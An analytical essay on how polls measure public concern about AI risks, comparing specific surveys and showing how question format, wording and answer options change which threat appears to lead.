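Most polls cover the subject indirectly, by asking about actors who already have power. Fox News asked voters whether Big Tech or big government was the greater threat to the country's future. *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 52 percent chose Big Tech and 47 percent big government, compared with 35 and 58 percent in 2019.

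The pollsters interviewed 1,002 registered voters from a national voter file on 12–15 June 2026, with a margin of error of 3 points. The margin on the gap between the two answers is about 6 points, so Big Tech's five-point lead could be chance. The change since 2019 is much less likely to be chance, as the share choosing Big Tech rose by 17 points and the share choosing big government fell by 11. Donald Trump, a Republican, was president in both years, so the shift doesn't just reflect which party held the White House.

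The question is a proxy for comparing corporate and state power. Chris Anderson, the Democratic pollster whose firm helps conduct the survey, thinks voters are asking whether rapid growth "has concentrated too much power in institutions largely outside of public accountability", which is close to the definition of the threat. But the question, as Fox News describes it, does not mention AI, and a voter could choose Big Tech because of social media, online shopping or the treatment of children's data. In American politics, "big government" has historically been a complaint about taxes and regulation, so voters who chose it weren't necessarily thinking of surveillance. Pollsters in other countries would struggle to translate the phrase.

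Voters in the Fox News poll also had to choose between the two actors, even if they feared the two working together. Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* (2026) reports a Morning Consult poll for the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, in which most registered voters were concerned about the president's close relationships with companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Fox News poll did not offer foreign states as an option either.

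Asked to describe AI in their own words, 10 percent of voters in the same poll called it frightening or dangerous, and 3 percent mentioned its potential for abuse. None of the answer categories Fox News lists is about who controls AI. In their own lives, 79 percent were confident that they control technology rather than the other way round. Some voters evidently feel in control of the technology they use and still regard the companies behind it as a threat to the country.

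### Trust in the leaders of AI companies

In Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll on AI, 74 percent of the adults surveyed had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (45 percent had none at all and 29 percent had not much). Another 21 percent had some trust, and 3 percent had a lot.

Asking people whether they trust AI leaders is an indirect way to measure the fear that those leaders will misuse their position. It doesn't show whether the distrust is about their honesty, competence or ambition. It also covers only one kind of actor. A respondent who distrusts AI executives may think it safe for the government to take over their companies, or may think that even worse.

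### Surveillance and the military

On 25 February 2026, while the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic, Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults online for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports that 53 percent were very concerned about the government using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Fifty-four percent called it too dangerous and a violation of privacy and civil liberties, while 30 percent thought it necessary for safety.

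Surveillance is a tool for concentrating power, so these questions serve as a proxy for fear of the state. They name the actor and what it does, which few other polls do. But they don't measure whether people fear a lasting concentration of power. Someone may dislike mass surveillance because it is intrusive and still expect courts and elections to stop it. In fact, 46 percent said the government should be able to use AI surveillance only on specific targets with a court warrant, an answer that makes sense only if courts can still restrain the government.

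Republicans were more likely to be very concerned about other nations using AI for military purposes against the United States (55 percent) than about mass surveillance by their own government (48 percent). Democrats were more likely to be very concerned about their own government's mass surveillance (59 percent) than about other nations' military use of AI (55 percent). An item that asked only about "governments gaining too much power through AI" would have hidden this difference.

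In a Morning Consult poll, 53 percent said AI companies should be allowed to restrict the use of their technology, including by banning domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while 29 percent said companies should have to give the military full access. Fifty-eight percent of Democrats and 43 percent of Republicans supported letting companies set restrictions.

Only 14 percent of respondents named AI companies as the institution they trust most on AI decisions, the same share as named the military. An independent scientific or ethics board led with 22 percent, and 25 percent weren't sure whom to trust. Many respondents must therefore have supported the companies' right to refuse without trusting the companies very much. They may have seen the refusal as a check on the government. The question measures which of two powerful actors respondents think should be able to stop the other, and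 it doesn't capture the view that neither should have the final say.

These opinions were also still forming. Although the dispute with Anthropic was in the news, 56 percent had heard little or nothing about it, and only 12 percent had heard a lot. The examples in a question strongly influence people without a settled view, and the examples here were surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the pollster had mentioned a company refusing to help defend the country against a cyberattack, the 53 percent might have been smaller.

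### Whether distrust of companies is fear of their power

The 74 percent in the Quinnipiac poll suggests that Americans regard AI leaders as important enough to worry about, since few people have views on the trustworthiness of executives whose decisions don't affect them. Other polls support this. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reports that 71 percent of 1,275 adults told YouGov in July 2026 that large technology companies and their chief executives have too much power, while 2 percent said too little. In a May poll of 2,064 adults, CBS News (2026) found that 78 percent think AI companies encourage the use of AI to "give themselves more power", including 83 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans.

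Concentration of power also requires a lack of checks, and the CBS News poll has some evidence on whether the public expects one. In that poll, 67 percent of respondents thought government policy probably or certainly would not make sure that AI is used appropriately. If the same proportions held in a single sample, at least 41 percent of Americans would both distrust the leaders of AI companies and doubt that the government will ensure AI is used appropriately. That combination seems close enough to the definition to be called concern about concentration of power.

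The argument against treating distrust of AI leaders as concern about their power is that people distrust many other groups too. In a survey with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that only 27 percent of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, barely more than the 24 percent who have some or a lot of trust in AI leaders. Most of those businesses buy AI and are in no position to dominate anyone. According to Axios, nearly half of the respondents in the July poll trusted no institution on its list, from small businesses to Congress, to manage the development of AI.

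People also distrust companies for reasons other than concentration of power. Many of the 73 percent in the Reuters/Ipsos poll who worried that AI companies do too little to prevent harm may have feared carelessness, which can be dangerous even in a company with no influence over the government. Their distrust would then be evidence that they fear accidents or misuse.

Even the questions that mention power have weaknesses. The Little Tech Association, which paid for the July poll, represents smaller technology companies and wants limits on their largest competitors. Its respondents were judging companies whose power had been growing for years before ChatGPT, and 90 percent were concerned about how large corporations handle their personal data. The CBS News question covers only whether AI companies want power, not whether they will get it. In the same poll, 71 percent also thought AI companies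 encourage AI use to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49 percent must attribute both motives to them.

Distrust is weak evidence that people fear concentrated power and no evidence of how they rank it. YouGov's March 2025 question is better evidence of this fear because it names both AI and the concentration of power. It found 74 percent concerned, which matches Quinnipiac's figure only by coincidence, since the two questions have different subjects. Indirect measures are more useful for trends because Fox News asked its question in both 2019 and 2026, and no direct question about AI and power has a comparable history.

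### A question that names the actor

A useful question describes an outcome that some people will find alarming and others far-fetched. Even a question that names the company and the kind of control is not useful if it has only one reasonable answer. VPA (2023), a poll by a policy group at Vanderbilt University, found that three in four Americans agreed that Big Tech companies have too much power and should not control "all aspects of AI". That statement joins two claims, and hardly anybody would say that a company should control all aspects of AI.

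It also has to say which check fails. Without that, an item about a government watching its critics measures dislike of surveillance, and an item about rich AI companies measures dislike of inequality. A pollster could ask:

**How concerned are you, if at all, that this will happen in the next ten years?**

- A few AI companies become so powerful that the US government can no longer make them obey the law.
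- The US government uses AI to watch and silence its critics, so that voters can no longer remove the people in charge.
- China's government uses AI to become so powerful that the United States can no longer refuse its demands.

Each respondent should see only one of the three versions, chosen at random, alongside one item on misuse and one on accidents. Showing everyone all three would give concentration of power three chances to be ranked first. With 1,500 respondents, about 500 would see each version, and the margin of error for each would be about 4.4 points before any design effect. A sample this size could detect a large difference between fear of companies and fear of the government, but not a small one.

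A poll on national security also needs to mention national security in the question. In July 2025, Napolitan News Service (2025) found that 59 percent of registered voters think AI gives more power to the companies that create it than to the people who use it. In the same survey, 41 percent saw AI as a serious threat to national security, 23 percent did not and 36 percent were unsure. These figures don't show whether respondents see the companies' power as a threat to national security. To find out, the pollster could replace "How concerned are you, if at all, that this will happen" with "How serious a threat to US national security would it be if this happened", and offer "not sure" as an answer.

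## Choosing between ratings, rankings and forced choices

A pollster who has worded an item for each of the three threats still has to decide how people will answer. That decision alone can change which threat comes first. Imagine 100 people with these views:

| Respondents | Misuse | Accidental harm | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Somewhat concerned | Not concerned | Very concerned |
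| 34 | Somewhat concerned | Very concerned | Not concerned |
| 26 | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Somewhat concerned |

In a hypothetical poll, respondents rate their concern about each threat. If the pollster adds "very" and "somewhat" concerned together, misuse comes first with 100 percent, followed by concentration of power with 66 and accidental harm with 60. If the pollster asks the same people to name the greatest threat, concentration of power comes first with 40 percent, followed by accidental harm with 34 and misuse with 26. Both results are accurate, and nobody has changed their mind, because everyone is at least somewhat concerned about misuse but most consider another threat greater.

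### Ratings

A rating question is easy to answer, even by telephone, and the figure for each threat depends little on what else is on the list. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, without asking about any other cause, and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. A second YouGov poll that month asked 1,000 adult citizens about AI and eight other possible causes, such as nuclear weapons and climate change, and the figure for AI was again 46 percent. YouGov had changed several other things between the two polls, so the match may be partly coincidence, but in a forced choice, adding eight options would almost certainly have lowered AI's share.

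The drawback is that people can be concerned about everything. In the second poll, the shares for the nine possible causes of the end of humanity add up to 418 percentage points, so the average respondent was concerned about more than four of them. One in ten was concerned about all nine, including an alien invasion, and 17 percent were concerned about none. These 27 percent raised or lowered all nine shares equally, so they did not affect the order of the causes.

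Ratings of specific dangers can also be illogically high. In the same poll, 43 percent were concerned about the end of the human race in general, but 66 percent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it, even though anyone with the second concern should also have the first. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific scenario more believable than a general one that includes it. A list of vivid threats will therefore tend to produce more concern than a single question about AI.

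Experts' ratings bunch together too, as the severity scores in the MIT-led study did. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked practitioners to rate diplomatic and geopolitical risks from AI from one to five, all the averages fell between 2.83 and 3.79. More than a third of respondents gave the top rating to the lack of international norms for military AI, but none gave it to any other risk. That is strange for a group of this size and may reflect a problem with the question or the data, so even the gap between the top item and the rest may be unreliable.

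Ratings also tend to rise and fall together over time. Startup Daily reported on research in which Australians' perceptions of threat increased for all 15 threats on the list between November 2024 and July 2025. A pollster can't determine from the ratings alone whether all 15 threats had grown or Australians had become more anxious in general.

Pollsters can rank risks more clearly from ratings by reporting only the highest category. In the IST survey, 90 percent of the cybersecurity specialists called AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of software flaws a critical or high risk, a figure too close to 100 to leave much room for comparison. Only 52 percent called it critical, compared with 35 percent for AI-amplified social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and 10 percent for automated analysis of threat content. The method separated these risks because respondents used "critical"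 sparingly. It would also change the result for the imaginary group above, where counting only the "very concerned" puts concentration of power first, as the forced choice did.

Ratings are the right choice when the pollster wants to know how many people care about a threat, or whether concern about it is growing. They also suit repeated polls, because the pollster can add a new threat later without making the old figures useless. They are a poor choice for finding out which of three threats people would deal with first.

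### Forced choices

A forced choice puts threats in order by letting each person vote for only one, so the order depends on which threats the pollster offers. In the imaginary group, concentration of power wins when all three threats are offered. If the pollster drops accidental harm, the 34 people who feared it most must choose between the other two. They are somewhat concerned about misuse and not at all about concentration of power, so they choose misuse, which now wins by 60 to 40. A two-way result like Quinnipiac's, with humans 19 points ahead of AI agents, might also look different if the poll added a third option about companies or governments gaining too much power.

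Two April 2023 polls about human extinction show how much a forced choice can hide about how strongly people feel. They asked about the same danger but got answers that seem impossible to reconcile. Neither is a guide to what Americans think now.

YouGov's 46 percent combines the people who were very concerned (18 percent) and somewhat concerned (28 percent) about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults to pick one answer to "Which of the following do you think is most likely to cause human extinction?" After adjusting the sample to resemble the population, it estimated that 4 percent of adults would pick AI, 42 percent nuclear war and 8 percent a pandemic.

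Part of the 42-point gap arises because one poll asked about concern and the other about likelihood, and people can be concerned about an event they think is improbable. YouGov also asked about likelihood, again with a separate rating for each cause, and 44 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would end humanity. Replacing concern with likelihood therefore accounts for about two of the 42 points.

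Rethink Priorities also asked people to rate the danger from AI by itself. It estimated that 9 percent of adults thought extinction caused by AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 percent within 50 years. The 50-year figure is half of YouGov's 44 percent. One likely reason is that YouGov's question about AI had no deadline. Another is that Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely" as an answer below "moderately likely". The two samples may also have differed, as both came from online volunteers.

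The remaining drop, from 22 percent to 4, occurred within one poll, among the same respondents. The question that produced the 4 percent had no deadline, which should have made extinction by AI easier to accept, so a rating without a deadline would probably have exceeded 22 percent. Having to choose one cause therefore removed at least about 18 points. In the discussion under the report, a member of the Rethink Priorities team made a related point: many people could have had AI as their second choice, and the results would not have shown it.

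The order of the threats also differed between the polls, because of the question rather than the format. When YouGov asked people to rate their concern, AI came fifth of nine causes, ahead of an asteroid impact by 46 percent to 37. Asteroids ranked ahead of AI in the Rethink Priorities poll, which used a forced choice, but they also did so when YouGov's respondents rated likelihood. In those ratings, AI came ahead of only two causes, alien invasion and a worldwide inability to have children. People seem to have found an asteroid more likely and AI more worrying. The format accounted for much of the difference in size.

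A forced choice is right when someone has to choose, for example when a department can fund only one new programme and wants to know which threat the public would address first. The options should be few and should not overlap. Headlines should never present the result as the share of people who fear a threat.

### Scoring a top-three ranking

A top-three ranking recovers some of the second choices that a forced choice loses. It also raises a new problem, because a pollster can add up the answers in more than one way. The simplest is the share of people who put a threat anywhere in their top three, which is what the 72 percent for adversarial misuse in the IST survey means. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also calculated an average score for ranking questions, giving three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for a threat that the respondent left out. If f₁, f₂ and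 f₃ are the fractions of respondents who ranked a threat first, second and third, then

share = f₁ + f₂ + f₃

score = 3f₁ + 2f₂ + f₃

Ordering threats by the share of people who rank them in their top three can give a different result from ordering them by average score. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 60 rank disinformation third, 30 rank loss of control first, and nobody else ranks either. Disinformation has the larger share, 60 percent to 30. But if a first place earns three points and a third place earns one, loss of control has the higher average score, 0.9 to 0.6.

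The share treats a third place as equal to a first place, and the score treats a first place as worth three third places. Respondents only gave an order, so neither weighting is the correct one. In this example, loss of control leads if a first place counts for more than twice as much as a third place, and disinformation leads if it counts for less. The share is better for measuring how many people have a threat on their minds, and the score is better for finding out what people would put at the top of the agenda.

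IST reports shares for threats to national security in general, but it ranks the risks of military AI by score. AI speeding up decisions beyond human command scores highest, followed by autonomous weapons that kill without human authorisation, then adversaries' AI eroding American technological superiority. The general threats might not stay in the same order if IST scored them too. A threat's score must lie between its share (if every mention is a third place) and three times its share (if every mention is a first place). Adversarial misuse, at 72 percent, would therefore score between 0.72 and 2.16, and disinformation, at 51 percent, between 0.51 and 1.53.

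Because those ranges overlap, the shares don't prove that misuse would also lead by score. It probably would, since disinformation could overtake it only if practitioners tended to put misuse low in their top three and disinformation high. The order of cybersecurity vulnerabilities and ceding agency to AI, which tied at 39 percent, is less certain, because one could have many first places and the other mostly thirds. The easiest solution is to publish the number of first, second and third places for every option, as IST did for threats from AI-enabled information operations, so that readers can apply their own weights.

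People can take a threat seriously and still rank it low. In a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), 87 percent agreed that AI can infer sensitive information from open sources, but only 6 percent ranked this ability among their top three threats. IST calls this a mismatch and suggests that a lack of technical expertise may be part of the reason. A simpler explanation is that the first question was about what AI can do, while the second limited people to the three worst dangers to the country. A well-informed official could agree that AI has this ability, worry about it, and still rank biological weapons higher. For the same reason, the 39 percent who ranked ceding agency in their top three are not the only practitioners concerned about it, although IST describes them as the share who are "specifically concerned".

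Top-three rankings suit long lists and respondents who know the subject. They don't work well by telephone, because few people can remember eight options while they sort them.

### The chance baseline

The share of people who put an option in their top three also means little without the length of the list. If people picked three of k options at random, each option would have a 3/k chance of being in a person's top three, which is 50 percent with six options and 10 percent with 30. When everyone picks three, 3/k is also the average share across all the options, however carefully people choose. An option above that baseline has received more mentions than the average option.

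Startup Daily reports that the Australian research asked people in November 2024 to choose national priorities from a list of four. "Safe and peaceful communities" was the first choice of 35 percent, and 64 percent chose it first or second. If people had chosen at random, those figures would have been 25 and 50 percent, so chance alone would account for 25 of the 29 points between them.

In the MIT-led study, the experts picked three of 24 risks, so the baseline is 12.5 percent, or slightly less if some picked fewer. IST's written findings don't state how many options its list had, but if the five known shares all come from the same list, it had at least eight. Those shares leave 93 of the 300 points for the other options. No other option can have more than 39 points, or it would have been among the leaders. Two more options could hold at most 78 points, so there must have been at least three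 more. IST's baseline is therefore 37.5 percent or lower.

| Threat | Survey | Share | Chance baseline | Share divided by baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial misuse | IST | 72% | 37.5% or less | 1.9 or more |
| Automated disinformation | IST | 51% | 37.5% or less | 1.4 or more |
| Ceding agency to AI | IST | 39% | 37.5% or less | 1.0 or more |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | MIT | 26.8% | 12.5% | 2.1 |
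| Power centralization | MIT | 23.5% | 12.5% | 1.9 |

Measured against their baselines, the practitioners' 72 percent and the AI specialists' 26.8 percent look much more alike. Relative to its baseline, misuse did slightly worse than weapons and cyberattacks did in the MIT study if IST's list had exactly eight options, and slightly better if it had nine or more. The 39 percent for ceding agency could be almost exactly what random ticking would produce, but with 12 options it would be well above the baseline of 25 percent.

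Dividing by the baseline isn't entirely fair to IST, however, because a share can't exceed 100 percent. With eight options the highest possible result is 2.7 times the baseline, and with 24 options it is eight times. A fairer comparison may be how far each share has moved from its baseline towards 100 percent:

(share − baseline) / (100 − baseline)

For misuse in the IST survey, this is 34.5 divided by 62.5, or 55 percent, and it would be higher with a longer list. For weapons and cyberattacks in the MIT study, it is 14.3 divided by 87.5, or 16 percent. By this measure, the practitioners agreed much more closely on their greatest threat than the AI specialists did, but some of that agreement may come from the breadth of IST's misuse option.

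### Splitting a threat

Splitting a threat into narrower options can move it from first place to last in a forced-choice poll. Suppose another 100 people each choose one threat from a list of three. Misuse comes first with 40 votes, while accidental harm and concentration of power get 30 each. The pollster then replaces misuse with four kinds of misuse: biological weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and fraud. If the 40 people divide equally among these, each kind gets 10 votes and falls behind the other two threats.

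If a single-choice question splits misuse into four options and each gets 10%, the pollster can add the shares back together. Adding doesn't work for a top-three ranking, because it would count some people more than once. The ranking can also understate the other threats. Someone who mainly fears misuse may fill all three places with kinds of misuse, leaving out accidental harm and concentration of power, which they would have ranked second and third on a shorter list.

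People without a firm opinion also raise the combined total for a threat that is split into several options. If 30 of 100 people pick an answer at random, about 10 of them will pick misuse when it is one of three options, and about 20 will when four of six options are kinds of misuse. Splitting a threat makes each part look smaller and can make the whole look larger, and a sponsor could use either effect to get the result it wanted.

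The MIT-led study divides its 24 risks into groups of unequal size, with three under malicious use and six each under failures of AI systems and under social, economic and environmental harm. An expert picking three risks at random would have a 34 percent chance of including at least one from malicious use and a 60 percent chance of including at least one from a group of six. Anyone who combines the experts' picks into broader categories should compare them with those figures, not with 12.5 percent, which is the chance of picking any single risk. Saeri and colleagues kept their categories broad because experts already had to judge each risk in several ways, and a finer list would have overburdened them.

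Pollsters have two good ways to prevent the problem. They can give every threat the same number of items, such as two each for misuse, accidents and concentration of power, although the items also need to be about equally broad. Or they can first ask which of the three threats is greatest, and then which kind of that threat worries the person most. Asking in two steps keeps misuse at 40 in the example and still shows whether those 40 people had biological weapons or fraud in mind.

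### Best-worst scaling

Best-worst scaling, which market researchers also call MaxDiff, partly solves the problem of long lists. Respondents see a small set of threats, usually four or five, and pick the most and least worrying. They repeat this with other sets until they have seen each threat several times. With 12 threats, nine sets of four would show each threat three times. Choosing between four threats is much easier than ranking 12. Once a person has picked the most and least worrying of four, the pollster knows the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except the two in the middle.

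The simplest score for each threat is

(times chosen as most worrying − times chosen as least worrying) / times shown

With three threats, the 100 people in the table at the start of this section need only one set. The 40 people who find concentration of power most worrying find accidents least worrying. Another 34 find accidents most worrying and concentration of power least worrying. The 26 who fear misuse most are equally concerned about the other two, so we can assume that half of them name each as least worrying. Concentration of power therefore scores (40 − 34 − 13)/100, or −0.07, and accidents score (34 − 40 − 13)/100, or −0.19. Misuse scores 26/100, or 0.26, because nobody finds it least worrying. Misuse came last in the forced choice but comes first here, because this method also counts people's views of the threats they didn't put first.

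Splitting a threat into several options distorts the results less when people choose from several sets than when they make a single forced choice. A person who mainly fears misuse can pick biological weapons in one set and cyberattacks in the next, so the kinds of misuse don't have to share one vote. They still compete when two appear in the same set, so this only partly solves the problem. Breaking misuse into four kinds also gives it four chances of coming first.

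With nine sets, a single best-worst scaling question takes nine screens and 18 decisions, and bored respondents start to click carelessly. The method is impractical by telephone. The IST questionnaire took up to 50 minutes without it, and few officials would have welcomed a longer one. The scores are also purely relative, because each set produces one "most" and one "least". When every threat appears equally often, the scores add up to zero whether respondents are terrified of all the threats or indifferent to them. Pollsters therefore need at least one rating question as well, to show the general level of concern. Best-worst scaling is worth the effort for an online survey with a dozen or more threats, such as Clearer Thinking's list of 16 concerns, when the sponsor needs a reliable order from top to bottom.

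Asking people to divide 100 points among the options also measures both the order and the strength of their preferences. IST did this with funding for six combinations of AI and other technologies. AI with software and cybersecurity received an average of 22 points, compared with an even share of 16.7, and each of the other five was within two points of an even share. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues checked whether strong opposing preferences had cancelled out, and found that most people had spread their points over nearly all six. So point allocations can bunch together as badly as ratings. The method suits questions about budgets, where the actual decision is how to divide a fixed sum, but it may be too demanding for the public. Even among IST's practitioners, 19 of 111 forecast the arrival of advanced AI with dates in an impossible order, such as a later date for a 10 percent chance than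 for a 50 percent chance.

A poll that compares only misuse, accidental harm and concentration of power doesn't need these methods. The pollster can ask people to rate each of the three and then ask which one worries them most. This takes four short questions, works by telephone, and gives both the level of concern and the order. The pollster can also look at the two kinds of answer together. For the imaginary group, the pollster could report that everyone was concerned about misuse, 40 percent put concentration of power first, and 34 percent weren't concerned about concentration of power at all. The last figure would matter to a politician deciding whether to campaign on the issue, and a forced choice alone wouldn't have shown it.

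## Wording the question and ordering the answers

Even those four short questions can mislead if their wording favours one of the threats. The best test for this is a split sample, in which the pollster randomly divides respondents in half and gives each half a different wording. Because the halves are random, a gap between them larger than sampling error comes from the wording. Comparing two separate polls is weaker evidence because their dates and samples differ too. Asking the same people both versions is also weaker because they may try to stay consistent with their first answer.

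The margin for the gap between the two halves is

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who gave an answer in each half, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the halves. With 500 people in each half and answers near 50 percent, the margin is 6.2 points before any design effect. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people can therefore detect only large effects, and most of the comparisons below don't come from split samples at all.

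### Naming an enemy

In 2025 Gallup asked Americans about the United States developing autonomous weapons that use AI for conflicts with other countries. Vigers and Lall report that 48 percent opposed this and 39 percent supported it. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other nations had developed such weapons first, 53 percent supported it and 32 percent opposed it.

Vigers and Lall mention no split sample, and their account reads as if the same people answered both questions. If they did, at least 14 percent of Americans moved to supporting the weapons once the question mentioned a rival. This shift isn't necessarily a bias, because someone can sensibly want one policy in an arms race and another in a world where nobody else has the weapons. Gallup published both results, and publishing only one would have been misleading.

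Naming a rival in a poll question can change which threat people are judging. If the question mentions only "AI weapons", people may picture a machine that kills the wrong people, which is an accident, while "AI weapons built by China" describes misuse.

Naming an enemy in a question may affect answers less than describing a hostile scenario. In the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, which dates from the Biden presidency, 66 percent thought it more important to keep dangerous models from "bad actors" than to provide the benefits of AI to everyone. In June 2026 the institute used more patriotic wording, and 71 percent preferred keeping powerful AI from "America's enemies" and maintaining the country's strategic advantage to giving developers the freedom to innovate. The five-point difference is weak evidence that the patriotic wording mattered, because the date, the sample and the alternative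 had also changed.

### Examples inside the question

Also in June 2026, AIPI asked 1,007 likely voters about letting government experts test advanced AI models before release. The full wording, given in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), presented the tests as a way to find national security risks, such as models that help with cyberattacks, bioweapons or nuclear attacks. Fifty-nine percent supported the tests, 23 percent opposed them and 18 percent weren't sure.

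All of those examples are misuse, because a model can only "help with" an attack that somebody wants to make. They leave out accidents, such as a military system misreading a radar signal, and concentration of power, such as a company that the government can no longer control. The 59 percent therefore measures support for testing against misuse, and it would be wrong to quote it as support for tackling national security risks from AI in general. The same voters were later asked about rules to stop AI "from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control", which covers misuse and loss of control but not ordinary accidents or concentration of power.

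Examples in a question could raise or lower concern, because they remind people of dangers they had forgotten but also narrow a broad category to the items listed. In the Clearer Thinking study, longer descriptions with examples barely changed the average score, but that doesn't rule out an effect on a vague phrase like "national security risks", which people have to interpret for themselves.

Adding culprits to a poll question probably only ever raises the level of concern it records, because anyone who fears even one of them can say they are concerned. In May 2026 Morning Consult asked 750 Republican voters how concerned they were that "foreign adversaries, terrorists, criminals, or hostile governments" could exploit advanced AI to seriously harm Americans. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) shows that 83 percent were very or somewhat concerned. For a fair comparison, a question about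 accidents would also need to list several causes of failure.

### "Could" and "will"

In July 2023 YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, which announced its founding together with the results. The institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* gives the share of voters who believe AI "could accidentally cause a catastrophic event" as 83 percent in its opening line and 86 percent in the list of findings a few lines later.

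*Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue that the research group AI Impacts updated until January 2024, lists the answers behind the claim. Of the voters, 28 percent thought such an event extremely likely, 25 percent very likely, 33 percent somewhat likely and 7 percent not at all likely. The first three figures add up to 86 percent, so the 83 percent that the AI Policy Institute still shows on its home page is probably a mistake.

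The three points matter less than the wording. Nearly anything *could* happen, so a respondent may rate a catastrophe "somewhat likely" just to acknowledge that it is possible. The answer options that AI Impacts lists are also unbalanced, with three degrees of likely and only one of unlikely. If "believe" means rating the event at least very likely, the figure is 53 percent.

In the same release, AIPI announced that 76 percent of voters believe AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. According to AI Impacts' summary, that figure is the total who were extremely, very or somewhat *concerned* about such a threat. Someone can be somewhat concerned about a threat without believing it will happen. AIPI also reported that 72 percent favored slowing AI down and 8 percent favored speeding it up. These figures appear to come from two different questions, one that split 72 percent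 to 12 and another that split 82 to 8.

AIPI reported no version with "will", so whether that wording would have produced a lower figure is a guess. Other polls can't settle it because the events in them differ. In a survey the Future of Life Institute published in 2025, half of Americans considered it very likely that advanced AI *will* do humanity significant harm "if developed without proper safeguards". That condition makes it easy to agree. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 67 percent thought AI *will* have unpredictable consequences that people ultimately can't control, and 61 percent thought the uncontrollable effects *could* put humankind's future at risk. The "will" item drew more agreement because it described a milder outcome. To isolate the verb's effect, a pollster would have to describe one event and give each half of the sample a different verb.

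### Arguments for and against

Many policy questions give a case for each side before asking for a view. AIPI asked about government oversight of advanced AI in six consecutive questions in June 2026:

| Oversight option | Arguments shown | Favour | Favour the alternative or oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing for national security risks | Both sides | 59% | 23% | 18% |
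| Formal safety review before release | Both sides | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| Required instead of voluntary review | None | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| More focus on safety review than on AI opportunity | Both sides | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| Review like that for new drugs instead of light-touch oversight | Both sides | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Government-led instead of company-led standards | Both sides | 62% | 24% | 14% |

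The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) adds two more questions, which extend the range to 78 percent, and concludes that support for oversight persists however one frames the question. Its methodology section attributes the range to "split-sample experiments", but the crosstabs list 1,006 or 1,007 respondents for each of the eight questions, so nearly everyone answered all eight. In a split sample, each version would have had about 500 respondents.

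The range therefore covers eight different proposals, put to the same people one after another. It is good evidence that a majority of likely voters in this panel favour some kind of oversight, but it can't show how any argument affected their answers. The question without arguments drew 65 percent, in the middle of the six. Perhaps the arguments cancelled each other out, or perhaps voters paid them little attention. If voters saw the questions in their printed order, the one with the lowest support came first, and the warnings in the earlier questions may have raised support in the later ones.

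Three polls from April 2023 on pausing AI development are stronger evidence that arguments affect answers, though they are also separate polls and a poor guide to opinion now. In the first, YouGov gave 20,810 adults only the case for a six-month pause, and 69 percent supported it. A second YouGov poll with modified questions found 58 percent support. Rethink Priorities presented arguments for and against and found 51 percent. It had also changed the question to reduce demand effects, in which respondents work out which answer the pollster hopes for and give it.

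Balance also depends on which arguments the pollster picks. In the earlier AIPI survey, respondents were told that supporters of releasing powerful AI models openly argued this would keep power from being "concentrated in the hands of a few entities". They were also told that opponents argued bad actors could use the models to build biological weapons and spread propaganda. Fifteen percent wanted the models released, 56 percent didn't, and 29 percent didn't know. This is one of the few questions in which Americans had to weigh an argument about concentrated power against one about misuse. But biological weapons are easier to picture than concentrated power, especially when the powerful are described only as "a few entities". Some people may also fear concentrated power but doubt that open release would prevent it.

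### Loaded premises

A question has a loaded premise when respondents must accept a disputed claim to answer it. In its May 2026 poll, ARI told Republican voters that Donald Trump could sit down with China and "force them to agree to American rules on artificial intelligence". ARI said the rules would stop terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, keep AI from ever controlling nuclear weapons, and ensure that America set the global standard. Forty-seven percent strongly supported negotiating such an agreement, 30 percent somewhat supported it, and 9 percent opposed it.

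The question assumes that the negotiation would succeed and omits what the United States would give in return. A Republican who distrusts any deal with Beijing could say so only by opposing a successful agreement made by a president of their own party. The agreement also combines a measure against misuse, one against accidents with nuclear weapons and a claim about national power, so nobody can tell which of them the 77 percent wanted.

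It is harder to say how much Trump's name added. In the same poll, 76 percent supported letting the government test AI systems for national security risks before release, in a question that told voters Trump was considering the plan. A month later, AIPI asked about nearly the same idea without mentioning him but with an argument from critics, and 65 percent of Republicans supported it. That gap is larger than sampling error would normally produce, but it could come from Trump's name, the critics' argument or the different panels. About 85 percent of ARI's respondents supported independent audits of AI companies in a question that mentioned no politician, which suggests that the name does not explain the high support for testing. ARI could have measured the name's effect at no extra cost by including "President Trump" in the question for only half of its sample.

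Answer options can also contain premises. AIPI's earlier survey asked whether regulation should focus on "weaker but known threats" or on "more dangerous but unknown threats". Fifty-three percent chose the more dangerous threats and 19 percent the weaker ones. Many people who want to tackle present-day harms such as bias would deny that these are weaker, but they could not choose the "known threats" option without accepting that description.

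### Human-like language and alarming stories

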